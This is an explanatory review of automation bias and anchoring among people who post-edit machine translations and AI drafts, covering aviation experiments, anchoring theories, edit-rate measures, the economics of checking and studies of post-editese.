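# Automation bias and anchoring when people edit machine-written drafts

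## What post-editing, automation bias and anchoring are

Post-editing is correcting a machine-produced text until it is fit for use, instead of writing or translating it oneself. It began with machine translation, and translators still do a great deal of it. Doctors, lawyers and data annotators now work in much the same way. A program supplies an AI draft, and a person reviews, edits and approves it and is responsible for the result. This protects readers only if the reviewer would notice a bad draft, and psychologists have given reasons to doubt that. People tend to follow automated output without checking it enough (automation bias), and what they see first influences what they decide later (anchoring).

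### From machine translation to AI drafts

The idea of having a person correct machine translations is nearly as old as machine translation. Nunes Vieira, Alonso and Bywood's *Introduction* to a journal issue on post-editing traces the idea to 1951, when Yehoshua Bar-Hillel wrote that translation needing high accuracy would have to be "mixed", with a "human partner" for the machine. Some early writers did not expect this partner to know the source language, because expert translators were scarce and someone who read only the target language could at least tidy the output. Such an editor can repair a clumsy sentence but has little chance of spotting a fluent one that is wrong. Professional translators now do the job, which has its own international standard.

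That standard is *Translation services* (2017), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It describes two levels of post-editing. Full post-editing is meant to produce a text comparable to a human translation. Light post-editing is meant to produce a "merely comprehensible text", with no attempt to match human work. ISO also distinguishes post-editing from translation because it involves three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version. Someone translating from scratch has only the source and the translation. Seeing the machine output can lead to automation bias and anchoring.

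"Light" and "full" post-editing describe the quality of the finished text, however many changes it takes to get there. People often take the terms to mean amounts of effort, according to *Machine Translation Post-Editing Levels*, by Nunziatini and Marg (2020) of the translation company Welocalize. A client might suppose, for example, that good Spanish output needs light post-editing and poor Finnish output needs full. Guidelines also conflict on the quality required. ISO calls for a style appropriate to the type of text, while the guidelines of TAUS, an industry body, allow a style below that of a native-speaking human translator. Whether a light post-editor should fix spelling and grammar is also unsettled. Two competent people can therefore follow their instructions and leave different things unchanged in the same draft.

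Machine translation is now common in the translation industry. *The status of post-editing in the language industry*, a book chapter, cites the European Language Industry Survey, which found that more than 30% of professional translation businesses used it in 2023, 40% in 2024 and over 50% in 2025. The technology has changed too. In *ISO 18587*, an article for a British association of translation companies, Crossley writes that the experts revising the standard wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation" to include generative AI and large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. ISO's rules do not allow a new title and scope for an existing standard, so the experts kept the old structure and put the new term into the draft.

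Work outside translation follows the same sequence. A program drafts a reply to a patient's message, and a doctor or nurse edits and sends it. Other software turns a recorded consultation into a clinical note. Lawyers revise contracts and court filings drafted by a model. Data annotators, who label examples used to train AI systems, often start from a pre-annotation, which is a machine-suggested label that they confirm or correct. In most of these jobs, the person sees a first suggestion, meaning a machine option seen before they form their own answer. When a program offers several options, "first suggestion" can also mean the one at the top of the list.

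### Automation bias

The idea of automation bias took shape in aviation research. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots' attention changes when cockpit computers take over the monitoring. In a study of pilots flying with computerised displays, they and their colleagues traced the resulting errors to pilots relying on the computer's messages instead of checking for themselves, or using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

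Skitka defines two forms of these errors in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite what that information shows.

The report's first experiment shows both. In a simplified flight simulator, eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always right.

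Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed a response. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses implies 59%.) On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. They also underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Doubting a machine in general does not seem to stop people from relying on it in a particular case.

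The aid still helped overall because it was right most of the time. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who did not. A machine can therefore improve the average result even if automation bias leads people into errors when the machine is wrong. The commission figure of 3.92 has no control group, because only someone with an aid can follow a bad directive. For text, translation from scratch can partly serve as a control, since it shows how often translators make the same mistake when no machine suggests it.

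Undergraduates using a simulator differ greatly from professionals doing their own work, but other research also supports the finding. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias produces both omission and commission errors when decision aids are imperfect. The term is now also used in writing about AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to over-reliance on AI systems and links it to harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

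Both kinds of error can occur when people review AI drafts. Suppose a drafted clinical note leaves out a patient's allergy, and nothing on the page shows that it is missing. A doctor who signs the note without adding the allergy makes an omission error. If the note instead gives a dose that the chart contradicts, a doctor who signs it makes a commission error.

### Anchoring

The classic demonstration of anchoring comes from *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that are African countries. The experimenters first spun a wheel of fortune in front of each person to get a number between 0 and 100. The person said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave an estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 for groups that started from 10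 and 45 for groups that started from 65.

Participants had no reason to think the wheel's number was related to the United Nations. Yet starting numbers 55 points apart led to answers 20 points apart, a little over a third of the original gap. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman say that people adjust away from the starting value, but not far enough.

People can also produce the starting value themselves. In another of their experiments, high-school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably each student multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated, so the descending order gave a higher starting point.

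What separates the two effects, then, is that automation bias depends on the source being a machine, and anchoring depends on having seen something first. A colleague's handwritten draft can anchor. A computer's verdict that arrives after a doctor has already reached a diagnosis can still produce automation bias, if the doctor drops a correct answer in its favour. A post-editor is exposed to both, because the draft comes from a machine and it comes first. Writers on AI sometimes run them together. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes "uncalibrated reliance" as a pattern in which the output anchors the clinician's judgment and the clinician settles any disagreement by deferring to the system. The first half of that is anchoring and the second half is closer to automation bias. (Sánchez offers it as one end of a continuum, and does not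 claim to have observed a type of clinician.)

To separate automation bias from anchoring, an experimenter would have to independently vary whether people believe a machine or a person wrote the suggestion and whether they see it before or after forming their own answer. Most studies compare people who have a machine draft with people who have none. This changes both factors at once, so either effect could explain a difference between the groups.

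One of Skitka's later studies isolates part of the question. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots with an engine on fire. The computer indicated that one engine was on fire and the gauges indicated the other, and the students knew the stated reliability of each. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choice was 0.01. When the sources differed in reliability, most students followed the more reliable one. So the machine label had little effect by itself when the competing evidence was equally prominent. This result may not fully apply to post-editing, because a post-editor gets no reliability score for each sentence and has to look for the competing evidence in the source text.

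The number on a wheel of fortune carries no information, so any influence it has is an error. A draft from a good system, however, is mostly right, so staying close to it is often sensible, and a final text that resembles it may simply be a good text. The draft's influence becomes a bias when people stick to it despite evidence that it is wrong, or when they end up with something worse than they would have produced alone.

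People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine output that is better than their own judgement. For example, a translator might delete a sound sentence because a machine wrote it. This is plausible because Nunes Vieira and colleagues cite research in which experienced translators held particularly negative views of post-editing, although disliking the work is different from doing it badly. A remedy for automation bias that only makes people more suspicious of machines could lead them to reject good output instead.

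### How to measure reliance on a draft

For running text, a common measure is the translation edit rate (TER), which is the number of word edits needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the reference text. If a post-editor shortens the machine sentence "The committee has taken the decision to close the office" to "The committee decided to close the office", that takes one replacement and three deletions. The edited version, which serves as the reference, has seven words, so TER is 4/7, or 0.57. If the machine writes "The tablets are safe for children" where the source has "not safe", inserting "not" is one edit against a reference of seven words, a TER of 0.14. The second correction is far more important but scores a quarter as much, because TER measures how much the editor changed, not whether the changes were right.

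When reviewers either keep or reject each suggestion, simple shares are enough to measure their reliance on the machine. The acceptance rate is the share of all suggestions, right or wrong, that reviewers keep. Undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions they keep, and overcorrection is the share of right suggestions they reject or change. Appropriate reliance means keeping the right suggestions and rejecting the wrong ones, which differs from accepting more or fewer suggestions overall.

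Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 100 drafts, of which 90 are sound and 10 are flawed.

| | Sound drafts kept (of 90) | Flawed drafts kept (of 10) | Acceptance rate | Undercorrection | Overcorrection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Reviewer B | 81 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 10% |

Reviewers A and B each check the same 100 drafts, ten of which are flawed, and accept 90. Reviewer A rejects all ten flawed drafts. Reviewer B rejects only one of them, so nine of the 90 drafts B accepts are flawed, the same proportion as in the original pile. Rejecting ten drafts at random would do as well on average.

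The algebra shows how little the acceptance rate settles. If *f* is the share of drafts that are flawed, *u* is undercorrection and *o* is overcorrection, then

acceptance rate = (1 − *f*)(1 − *o*) + *f* × *u*.

With 10% of drafts flawed and 90% accepted, this reduces to *u* = 9*o*. Undercorrection could then be anywhere from zero to 100%, with overcorrection between zero and about 11%. The acceptance rate does become informative when it exceeds the share of sound drafts. A reviewer who accepts 97 of these 100 drafts must have let at least seven flawed ones through. But that inference requires knowing how many drafts were flawed, and in everyday work usually nobody knows. The planted error, a mistake that experimenters put into machine output to see whether reviewers catch it, is useful for this reason.

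What counts as flawed also depends on the instructions. Nunziatini and Marg describe a client whose Spanish output was accurate and grammatical but addressed the reader informally, while its house style was formal. The usual guidelines for that level of service would have allowed this, but the client needed it changed. The two also typically train post-editors to use as much of the raw output as possible, to save time. A translator with that training will show a high acceptance rate and a low TER whether or not the draft has swayed their judgement, so a high acceptance rate alone does not prove bias.

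## Why a first suggestion might persist

Suppose a machine translates a clause in a lease as "the tenant may give notice" where the source has "must", and the post-editor approves it. The editor might have tidied the rest of the sentence and stopped once it read well. The draft might have brought to mind other leases in which "may" was correct. The editor might also have had a doubt but decided that looking it up would take too long, trusted the system, or been answering an email. The finished clause is the same in every case, but a bonus for accuracy might help an editor who skipped the check without helping one who checked and could think only of reasons for "may".

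Psychologists have proposed explanations along all these lines. They differ on what should make a wrong suggestion less likely to survive.

| Explanation | Why the suggestion survives | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | The reviewer starts from it and stops at the first acceptable version | More time, or a stronger motive to be accurate |
| Selective recall | It brings to mind knowledge that fits it | Thinking of reasons why it could be wrong |
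| Priming of words and syntax | People find it easier to produce wording they have just read | Writing without the draft in view |
| Effort | Accepting takes less work than rewriting | Making both equally laborious |
| Trust | The reviewer believes the source is reliable | Evidence that the source makes mistakes |
| Lapses of attention | The reviewer does not look closely | Fewer competing tasks |

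### Stopping at the first acceptable answer

In *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* (2006), Epley and Gilovich suggest that people adjust too little from an anchor because they stop once they reach a plausible answer. Someone estimating the freezing point of vodka might start from 0°C, know that this is too warm, and try lower numbers. If anything between −15°C and −35°C seems plausible, they will stop near −15°C, the end of the range closest to where they started.

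A sentence usually has many acceptable translations, so a post-editor who revises only until the sentence seems acceptable would stop at the one closest to the machine's. That could be harmless, but it produces errors when the editor judges a translation only by whether it reads well, because a fluent mistranslation passes that test without any changes.

If people stop adjusting too soon, paying them to be accurate should make them adjust further. In most experiments it has not, and a 2002 review concluded that "incentives reduce anchoring very little if at all". Epley and Gilovich explained this by proposing that people adjust only from anchors they come up with themselves. For example, a person asked when George Washington became president may think of 1776 and count forward. In the first study of *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), participants describing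 their reasoning mentioned adjustment only when they had produced the anchor themselves. Editors don't produce the machine draft, so on this view adjustment would play little part in post-editing.

In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found that a motive to be accurate pushed estimates further from the anchor when people knew which direction to go, whether the anchor was their own or the experimenter's. To show why direction matters, they imagine someone estimating the number of hairs on a buffalo after seeing the figure 500,000. The person guesses 520,000 and then learns that accuracy will be rewarded. Having had no idea whether to go up or down, they may well worry that they have already gone too far, and move back towards 500,000. If something similar holds for text, telling a post-editor to be careful would achieve less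 than telling them which errors are common in the drafts, such as dropped negations.

Later experiments on time pressure have cast doubt on the adjustment explanation. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the prediction that people with less time to adjust should end up closer to the anchor. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true figure was above or below some number. High anchors raised the estimates by an average of 1,567 km. A two-minute limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124 but did not significantly strengthen the anchoring. People under the limit did not report feeling more hurried, which weakens this test. In another study, with 368 people, a time limit cut the average answer time from about ten seconds to four, again with no significant change in anchoring. Across all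 four studies, with 898 participants, the correlation between time pressure and anchoring was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.045 to 0.086.

Röseler and colleagues still think some form of adjustment is the most promising theory, provided that people can move back towards the anchor as well as away from it. The experiments in *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) suggest another possible explanation, that people avoid adjustments that feel too extreme. An editor who has already changed eight words of a ten-word sentence might feel this way about changing the ninth, particularly if the agency has told them to keep as much of the draft as they can.

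When Röseler and colleagues changed how people answered, anchoring was strong for typed numbers, mixed for responses on a visual scale, and absent for choices between two options. An effect that depends this much on the form of the answer may not carry over to editing sentences, so evidence for anchoring in post-editing has to come from experiments on text.

### Recalling what fits

Strack and Mussweiler proposed that an anchor works by changing what people remember. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river of that length and thinks of facts that fit, such as the distance from the north of the United States to the south. Those facts then come to mind when the person has to estimate the river's length.

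Strack and Mussweiler, in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, tested anchoring on 32 students. Some were asked whether the Brandenburg Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres, and others were asked the same about 25 metres. They then estimated either its height or its width. Half the participants answered similar questions about Cologne Cathedral. When both questions were about the same dimension, estimates were 1.75 standard deviations higher after the high anchor than after the low one. When the dimension changed, the gap was only 0.24. If the number 150 had just stuck in people's minds, it should have affected width estimates as much as height estimates. The smaller gap would be expected if the anchor instead brought to mind facts about the gate's height, which are little help in estimating its width.

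The same idea can explain an odd result in Bahník and Strack's *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. People who compared New York's average yearly temperature with 102°F then gave higher estimates of its winter temperature, but not of its summer temperature. Presumably 102°F makes people think of hot days, which a question about summer would do anyway.

Later studies have cast doubt on the theory. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its main findings. Bahník's own later test, reported in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*, was also negative. Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified. That may be too strong, because the change-of-dimension result still needs an explanation, but a sample of 32 students is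 weak evidence for the theory.

Selective recall would matter most when the reviewer has to supply knowledge that is missing from the draft. If a drafted note attributes a patient's chest pain to anxiety, a doctor might more easily remember that the patient seemed nervous than that the patient's father had a heart attack. Rereading the note more carefully would not help much, because it does not mention the father's heart attack.

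Simmons and colleagues point out that a person can recall mostly facts that fit the anchor and also adjust away from it.

### Reusing words and sentence structures

Strack and Mussweiler wanted to show that something more than the number itself carried over in numeric anchoring. When people edit text, the words themselves might carry over. Psycholinguists have found that people tend to reuse sentence structures they have just met, which is called syntactic priming. Someone who hears "the boy handed the girl a book" is then more likely to describe a picture as "the man sent the woman a letter" than as "the man sent a letter to the woman". Recently read words become easier to produce in a similar way. A post-editor can see the draft throughout, whereas in such experiments the earlier sentence is often gone by the time the person speaks.

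If priming makes a first suggestion persist, editors should tend to keep the draft's choices even where they do not affect the meaning, such as word order or the choice between two synonyms. This would apply to careful and careless editors alike, whether a machine or a colleague wrote the draft. An editor could therefore catch every mistranslation and still produce a text that resembles machine output. Saving effort would also lead people to leave harmless wording alone, so the two explanations are easier to separate when an editor deletes a sentence and types a new one. Keeping the machine's structure then saves no typing, and priming becomes the likelier reason for any resemblance.

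### Effort, trust and attention

Accepting a sentence can take one keystroke, while rejecting it means working out what is wrong, finding something better and typing it. Even a reviewer with no opinion about machines therefore has a reason to lean towards acceptance. The reviewer may also know that the machine makes mistakes. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, report Wickens and Dixon's view that operators knowingly depend on an imperfect aid because they need their attention for other work.

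Trust doesn't seem to fully explain automation bias. The same review notes that people's ratings of how much they trust a tool predict well how often they use it. But Alberdi and colleagues also studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and found automation bias alongside reported mistrust of the software. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for other readers and cases.

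A first suggestion might persist even when the reader doesn't trust the software much. One possible reason is that readers demand more evidence before acting when software is also checking. A radiologist working alone who sees a faint, ambiguous feature might recall the patient to be safe. If software will also check the image, the same radiologist might wait for its result, see no mark, and decide against a recall. A post-editor could similarly leave a term that looks slightly off because the system, which highlights uncertain terms, has not highlighted it. False alarms could also contribute, because readers who spend time working out why the software marked a harmless spot have less time for the rest of the image.

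According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, a doctor who approves drafted replies between appointments should miss more errors than one who has set aside an hour for them, even if both trust the system equally.

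Alberdi and colleagues dislike the word "complacency". Researchers do not agree on how to define or measure complacency, and the word implies that the operator is at fault when the cause may be the tool or the workload. A manager who attributes errors to complacency will probably order training, which will not fix an interface that produces too many false alarms.

### What survey researchers found out about checking

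Survey organisations faced the same problem long before AI drafts. When people describe their job in their own words, a coder assigns the answer to a category, and a second coder may check the result. In dependent verification, the second coder sees the first one's choice and only confirms or corrects it. Pre-annotation and post-editing have the same structure, with a machine in the first coder's role.

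Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, took four principles from this research, which Lyberg and colleagues had set out in 2012, and applied them to AI suggestions:

1. People try to save mental effort, so they may accept a suggestion without fully evaluating it.
2. They rely on shortcuts instead of assessing each case. Beck and colleagues took first impressions as the shortcut, meaning that suggestions seen early on would shape how people treat later ones.
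3. Liking, familiarity or a sense that the source is competent can override reasoning.
4. They expect a system to follow some logic, so they assume a suggestion is there for a reason.

The principles about effort and liking correspond to explanations already in the table, but the expectation of logic adds a new one. An annotator who sees a strange label may suppose that the system is following a rule the annotator has missed, and look for an interpretation that makes the label right, even if the label is a random error. Beck and colleagues could not observe whether annotators think this way, so they derived no hypothesis from this principle and tested the others in their experiment with 2,784 people.

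Organisations often have two people label the same item and treat agreement as a sign that the label is right. If both saw the same suggestion, though, they may agree because of it. Beck and colleagues note that agreement can then overestimate the quality of the labels.

### Measuring the influence of a suggestion

Psychologists have two standard formulas for how far a suggestion moves an answer. The anchoring index compares groups that saw different anchors:

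anchoring index = (difference between the groups' median answers) / (difference between their anchors).

For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchor had no effect on the medians and 1 if the medians were as far apart as the anchors.

The weight of advice measures a single person who answers, sees a suggestion and answers again:

weight of advice = (final answer − own first answer) / (suggestion − own first answer).

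If a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 40%, a program suggests 60%, and the doctor settles on 45%, the doctor has given the program's advice a weight of 5/20, or 0.25. Röseler and colleagues mention that studies of this type typically find that people give too little weight to what others tell them. That is almost the reverse of anchoring, where people give some weight to a number that deserves none. The designs differ, though, because in advice studies the person already has an answer to defend when the advice arrives.

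Neither formula transfers directly to text. Both subtract one answer from another, which requires a numerical scale, and there is no midpoint between "may give notice" and "must give notice". An edit distance such as TER could replace the subtraction, but it does not distinguish important edits from trivial ones. The weight of advice also requires the reviewer's own first answer, which a post-editor normally doesn't write. It is undefined when the draft matches what the editor would have written, because the denominator is then zero, and this would happen very often with a good system.

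The idea behind the anchoring index can still be applied in a cruder form. Suppose one group of translators gets a draft with "begin" and another gets the same draft with "start" instead. If 70% of the first group and 20% of the second finish with "begin", the draft shifted that choice by 50 percentage points. This figure measures only the draft's influence, which is harmless when the choice is between "begin" and "start".

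### Whether accepting is rational

An economist might object that there is no bias here to explain. Checking costs time, most suggestions are right, and a sensible person does not verify everything. This can be written as a condition. Let *p* be the chance that a suggestion is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. Then checking pays when

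*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *d* = 0.7, *L* = 500 and *c* = 5, with *L* and *c* in the same currency. When 2% of suggestions are wrong, a check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × 500 = 7, which is more than 5. When 1% are wrong, it is worth only 3.5, and the reviewer does better to accept the suggestion without checking. The break-even error rate is 5/350, or about 1.4%. A modest improvement in the machine can therefore make checking no longer worthwhile.

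The objection is right that leaving some errors unchecked doesn't show faulty reasoning. But that doesn't justify accepting everything, because *p* and *L* vary from one sentence to the next. If a drug dose is wrong only once in a thousand times but the loss is 50,000, checking it is worth 35. A rational reviewer would therefore look up the dose, even if they only skimmed the pleasantries.

The reviewer also has to know *p*, but someone who rarely checks rarely discovers errors, so their estimate of *p* can drift down and make checking look even less worthwhile. The calculation also treats *d* as fixed. If a draft makes contrary evidence harder to recall, it lowers *d*, and the reviewer may check and still approve the error. Skitka's students followed directives that their gauges contradicted, even though the right information was on the same screen.

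The evidence that incentives do little against anchoring does not necessarily refute the economist's prediction that a larger reward leads to more checking, because participants in those experiments typically have nothing to check. Someone who cannot look up the length of the Mississippi will not find it by trying harder. A post-editor has the source text, so paying more could in principle improve accuracy.

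The result changes when someone else bears the loss. A translator paid by the word checks on their own time, while a mistake may mostly hurt the client. Suppose the reviewer bears a tenth of the loss, so that *L* is 50 for them. At *p* = 2%, the check saves them 0.7 and costs them 5, so they lose by doing it, even though it would save everyone together 7 and ought to happen. Their break-even error rate is about 14%. Accepting without checking is then rational for the reviewer but bad for the patient or client, and reducing the reviewer's bias would not solve this. Someone has to pay for the reviewer's time or make them answerable for more of the loss. If an employer pays for the time while the reviewer carries the liability, the reviewer has an incentive to check too much.

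### Why people miss rare errors

People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as searches for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Searchers who seldom find anything seem to give up sooner on each image, and they become more likely to judge an ambiguous shape harmless.

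A reviewer of AI drafts looks for the machine's errors, and a better machine makes them rarer. Suppose an old system gets 100 sentences in every 1,000 wrong and the editor misses 20% of them, leaving 20 errors in the final text. A new system gets only 20 wrong, but the editor, now used to clean drafts, misses half. Undercorrection has risen from 20% to 50%, but readers are better off because only 10 errors remain.

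The number of surviving errors does not have to fall. If the new system had only halved the number of flawed sentences, to 50, and the editor missed half of those, 25 errors would remain instead of 20. The number falls only if the share of errors the editor misses grows by a smaller factor than the error rate shrinks. This count also doesn't measure how serious each error is. If the new system has mostly stopped making clumsy, obvious mistakes, a larger share of the remaining errors may be in sentences that read fluently.

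Some of this rise in misses could be rational, as in the previous calculation, because checking is worth less when *p* is low. It is hard to tell how much by counting misses alone. The size of the effect for text is also uncertain, because scanning a picture for a gun differs from comparing the meaning of two sentences. Still, the effect is a reason for caution about experiments with planted errors. If experimenters put a mistake in every third draft to collect enough data, participants may stay more alert than they would at work, where the next mistake might be a hundred drafts away.

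## What finished translations reveal about the machine draft

If a machine draft influences a post-editor, the finished translation should share more wording with the draft than the editor's unaided translation would. Some wording will match anyway, because a sentence like "Press the red button" leaves a translator few options. Researchers therefore need to compare the finished translation with a baseline to detect the draft's influence.

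A finished translation can be compared with the machine draft, but a low translation edit rate (TER) between the two may only mean that the draft was good. Translations of the same source from scratch can serve as a control, though few companies would pay to have a text translated twice. A cheaper substitute is the output of another machine translation system, which the editor never saw. If the post-edit is much closer to the draft than to this other output, the draft may have anchored the editor.

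### Closer to the old draft than to a new one

Suppose an old system drafts an instruction as "Insert the code for completing the order", and the editor changes it to "Enter the code to complete the order". That takes three replacements, and the edited version has seven words, so TER is 3/7, or 0.43. A newer system translates the same source as "Type in the code to finish your order". Turning this into the edited version takes three replacements and a deletion, so its TER is 4/7, or 0.57. The edited version is closer to the old draft, even though the new one has nothing wrong with it.

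In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Amazon with 24,220 segments translated from English into Hindi. Editors had corrected an older translation system's output, and the researchers later translated the same segments with a large language model.

| | Old system's draft to post-edit | Newer model's output to post-edit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean TER | 0.426 | 0.517 |
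| Median TER | 0.379 | 0.500 |
| Segments where this version was closer | 55.3% | 23.7% |

The remaining 21.0% of segments were equally far from both. The editors changed the drafts substantially, with a mean TER of 0.426, or more than four edits for every ten words. But when a segment was closer to one version, that version was the old draft more than twice as often as the other.

Dhaipule and colleagues argue that the two scores should be about equal if the editors had worked independently of the draft. That doesn't follow. One system may write more like Hindi translators than the other does, whoever is editing. The newer model was also running at a setting that makes its choice of words partly random, which could put it further from any human version. Translations from scratch would make it possible to correct for both:

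influence of the draft = (new to post-edit − old to post-edit) − (new to scratch − old to scratch),

where each term is a mean TER. The first bracket is 0.091 in Amazon's data. If people translating from scratch also came out 0.05 closer to the old system, only 0.041 would be left for the draft's influence. If they came out 0.05 closer to the new one, the influence would be 0.141. Amazon had no translations from scratch, so the second bracket is unknown.

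The researchers also used an AI classifier to select the segments, keeping post-edits that replaced formal words with conversational ones, simplified passive sentences or tidied the punctuation. This would have removed every segment that the editors left unchanged. Those segments have a TER of zero, so the full archive may be closer to the old drafts than these figures suggest. The classifier may also have removed segments that editors rewrote because the meaning was wrong, which would make the figures understate the amount of editing.

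### Post-editese

Researchers call the traits that distinguish post-edited texts from translations made from scratch "post-editese". In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) looked for these traits in three existing collections of translations. One test compared vocabulary variety, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so it scores 0.8. The table gives the scores relative to translation from scratch.

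| Texts and languages | Instructions to post-editors | Post-edits | Raw machine output |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | Light | −2.05% | −2.94% |
| News, English to German | Light | −1.81% | −3.62% |
| News, Spanish to German | Light | −1.27% | −5.91% |
| Subtitles, English to German | Light | −3.86% | −10.93% |
| Subtitles, English to French | Light | −1.17% | −6.04% |
| News, Chinese to English | Full | −4.76% | −6.96% |

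Post-edits had a less varied vocabulary than translations from scratch in all six comparisons, though the Spanish–German difference was not reliably significant. Raw machine output was even less varied. In the English–German subtitles, editors closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the machine output and translations from scratch. Post-edits also contained a smaller share of content words, and in five of the six comparisons their sentences were closer in length to the source sentences.

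These differences are small, and some of the comparisons are unfair. Volunteers, who may not have been professionals, translated the subtitles from scratch, while professionals did the post-editing. The European news texts were originally in Czech, and the people translating from scratch worked from the Czech, while the post-editors worked from a different source. The Chinese–English news has neither problem and shows the largest gap between post-edits and translations from scratch.

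Researchers do not always find post-editese. Toral cites a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a classifier using 55 features could pick out the post-edited texts among news translated from English into Dutch.

A simpler approach is to track how a single phrase is translated. For *Current evidence of post-editese*, Farrell had 42 translation students in Milan work on two short Wikipedia extracts in 2023. Each student was to translate one extract into Italian from scratch and post-edit a machine translation of the other. One extract contained "there are" four times. The translation program DeepL had translated it as *ci sono* three times and as the more formal *vi sono* once.

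| Italian for "there are" | From scratch (72 cases) | Post-edited (80 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| *ci sono* | 50% | 65% |
| *vi sono* | 7% | 24% |
| Anything else | 43% | 11% |

The draft's two phrases account for 57% of the cases in translations from scratch and 89% in post-edits. The rise in *vi sono* is particularly strong evidence of the draft's influence, because students rarely chose it unprompted. In the other extract, the share of cases using the draft's ways of translating "people" rose from 83% to 93%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the test overstates the certainty because it treated every occurrence as independent when each student had supplied several. The draft didn't influence everything, since post-editors split and joined sentences about as often as the translators did.

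Farrell could tell the two kinds of text apart with 70 to 75% accuracy just by counting one of these phrases. In an earlier test with six professional translators, the same method had been right every time. The machine drafts had changed between the two tests, so the lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that post-editors have become more independent. In the earlier work, DeepL translated "there are" as *ci sono* 90% of the time. When Farrell ran a longer text through it in 2023, it did so 50% of the time, the same as the students translating from scratch. The more a draft resembles human translation, the harder it is to detect in the finished text, even when the editor follows it closely.

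Machine drafts are also becoming less literal. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, scored how closely translations from English into 54 languages and regional varieties followed the wording and structure of the source. On a scale where higher means more literal, human translations averaged 0.582. Two older translation systems scored 0.615 and 0.619 with their usual way of choosing words, and the best recent language model in the study scored 0.594. The study doesn't show how much of a machine draft's literalness survives editing, because its human editors were revising other people's translations. Those editors tended to make the text freer, with about 44% of their changes making it less literal and 29% making it more so.

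In literature, the draft might also affect the tone. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (Castaldo, Monti and Castilho, 2026) compared Italian versions of a passage from Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*: drafts by three language models, the same drafts edited by professional literary translators, and a published human translation that served as the standard. The weakest draft, by a Mistral model, contained 636 words from a lexicon of emotional vocabulary. Editing raised this to 731, against 738 in the human translation. Part of the increase came from the text getting longer, since emotional words rose only from 31.4% to 32.4% of the text, compared with 33.3% in the human translation.

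The researchers then took the 20 most emotionally intense sentences of the published translation and counted how many came out with a similar intensity in each version. Editing raised the count from five to eight for GPT-3.5's draft and from six to seven for GPT-4's, but lowered it from six to four for Mistral's. Castaldo and colleagues suggest that a poor draft uses up the translator's attention on accuracy and fluency and leaves less for style. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of a few sentences judged against one translator's choices. (The percentages printed with these counts match a total of 13 sentences, not 20, so even the size of the effect is unclear.)

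### Are post-editors just following instructions?

An editor who leaves *ci sono* unchanged four times may only be doing what the client asked and paid for. Nunziatini and Marg typically train post-editors to keep as much of the draft as possible, and Farrell notes that the ISO standard recommends the same. In Toral's comparison, the translators of the European news texts had instructions to make only the changes needed for acceptable quality. Dhaipule and colleagues don't report what Amazon asked its editors to do or how it paid them, so compliance could explain that entire result.

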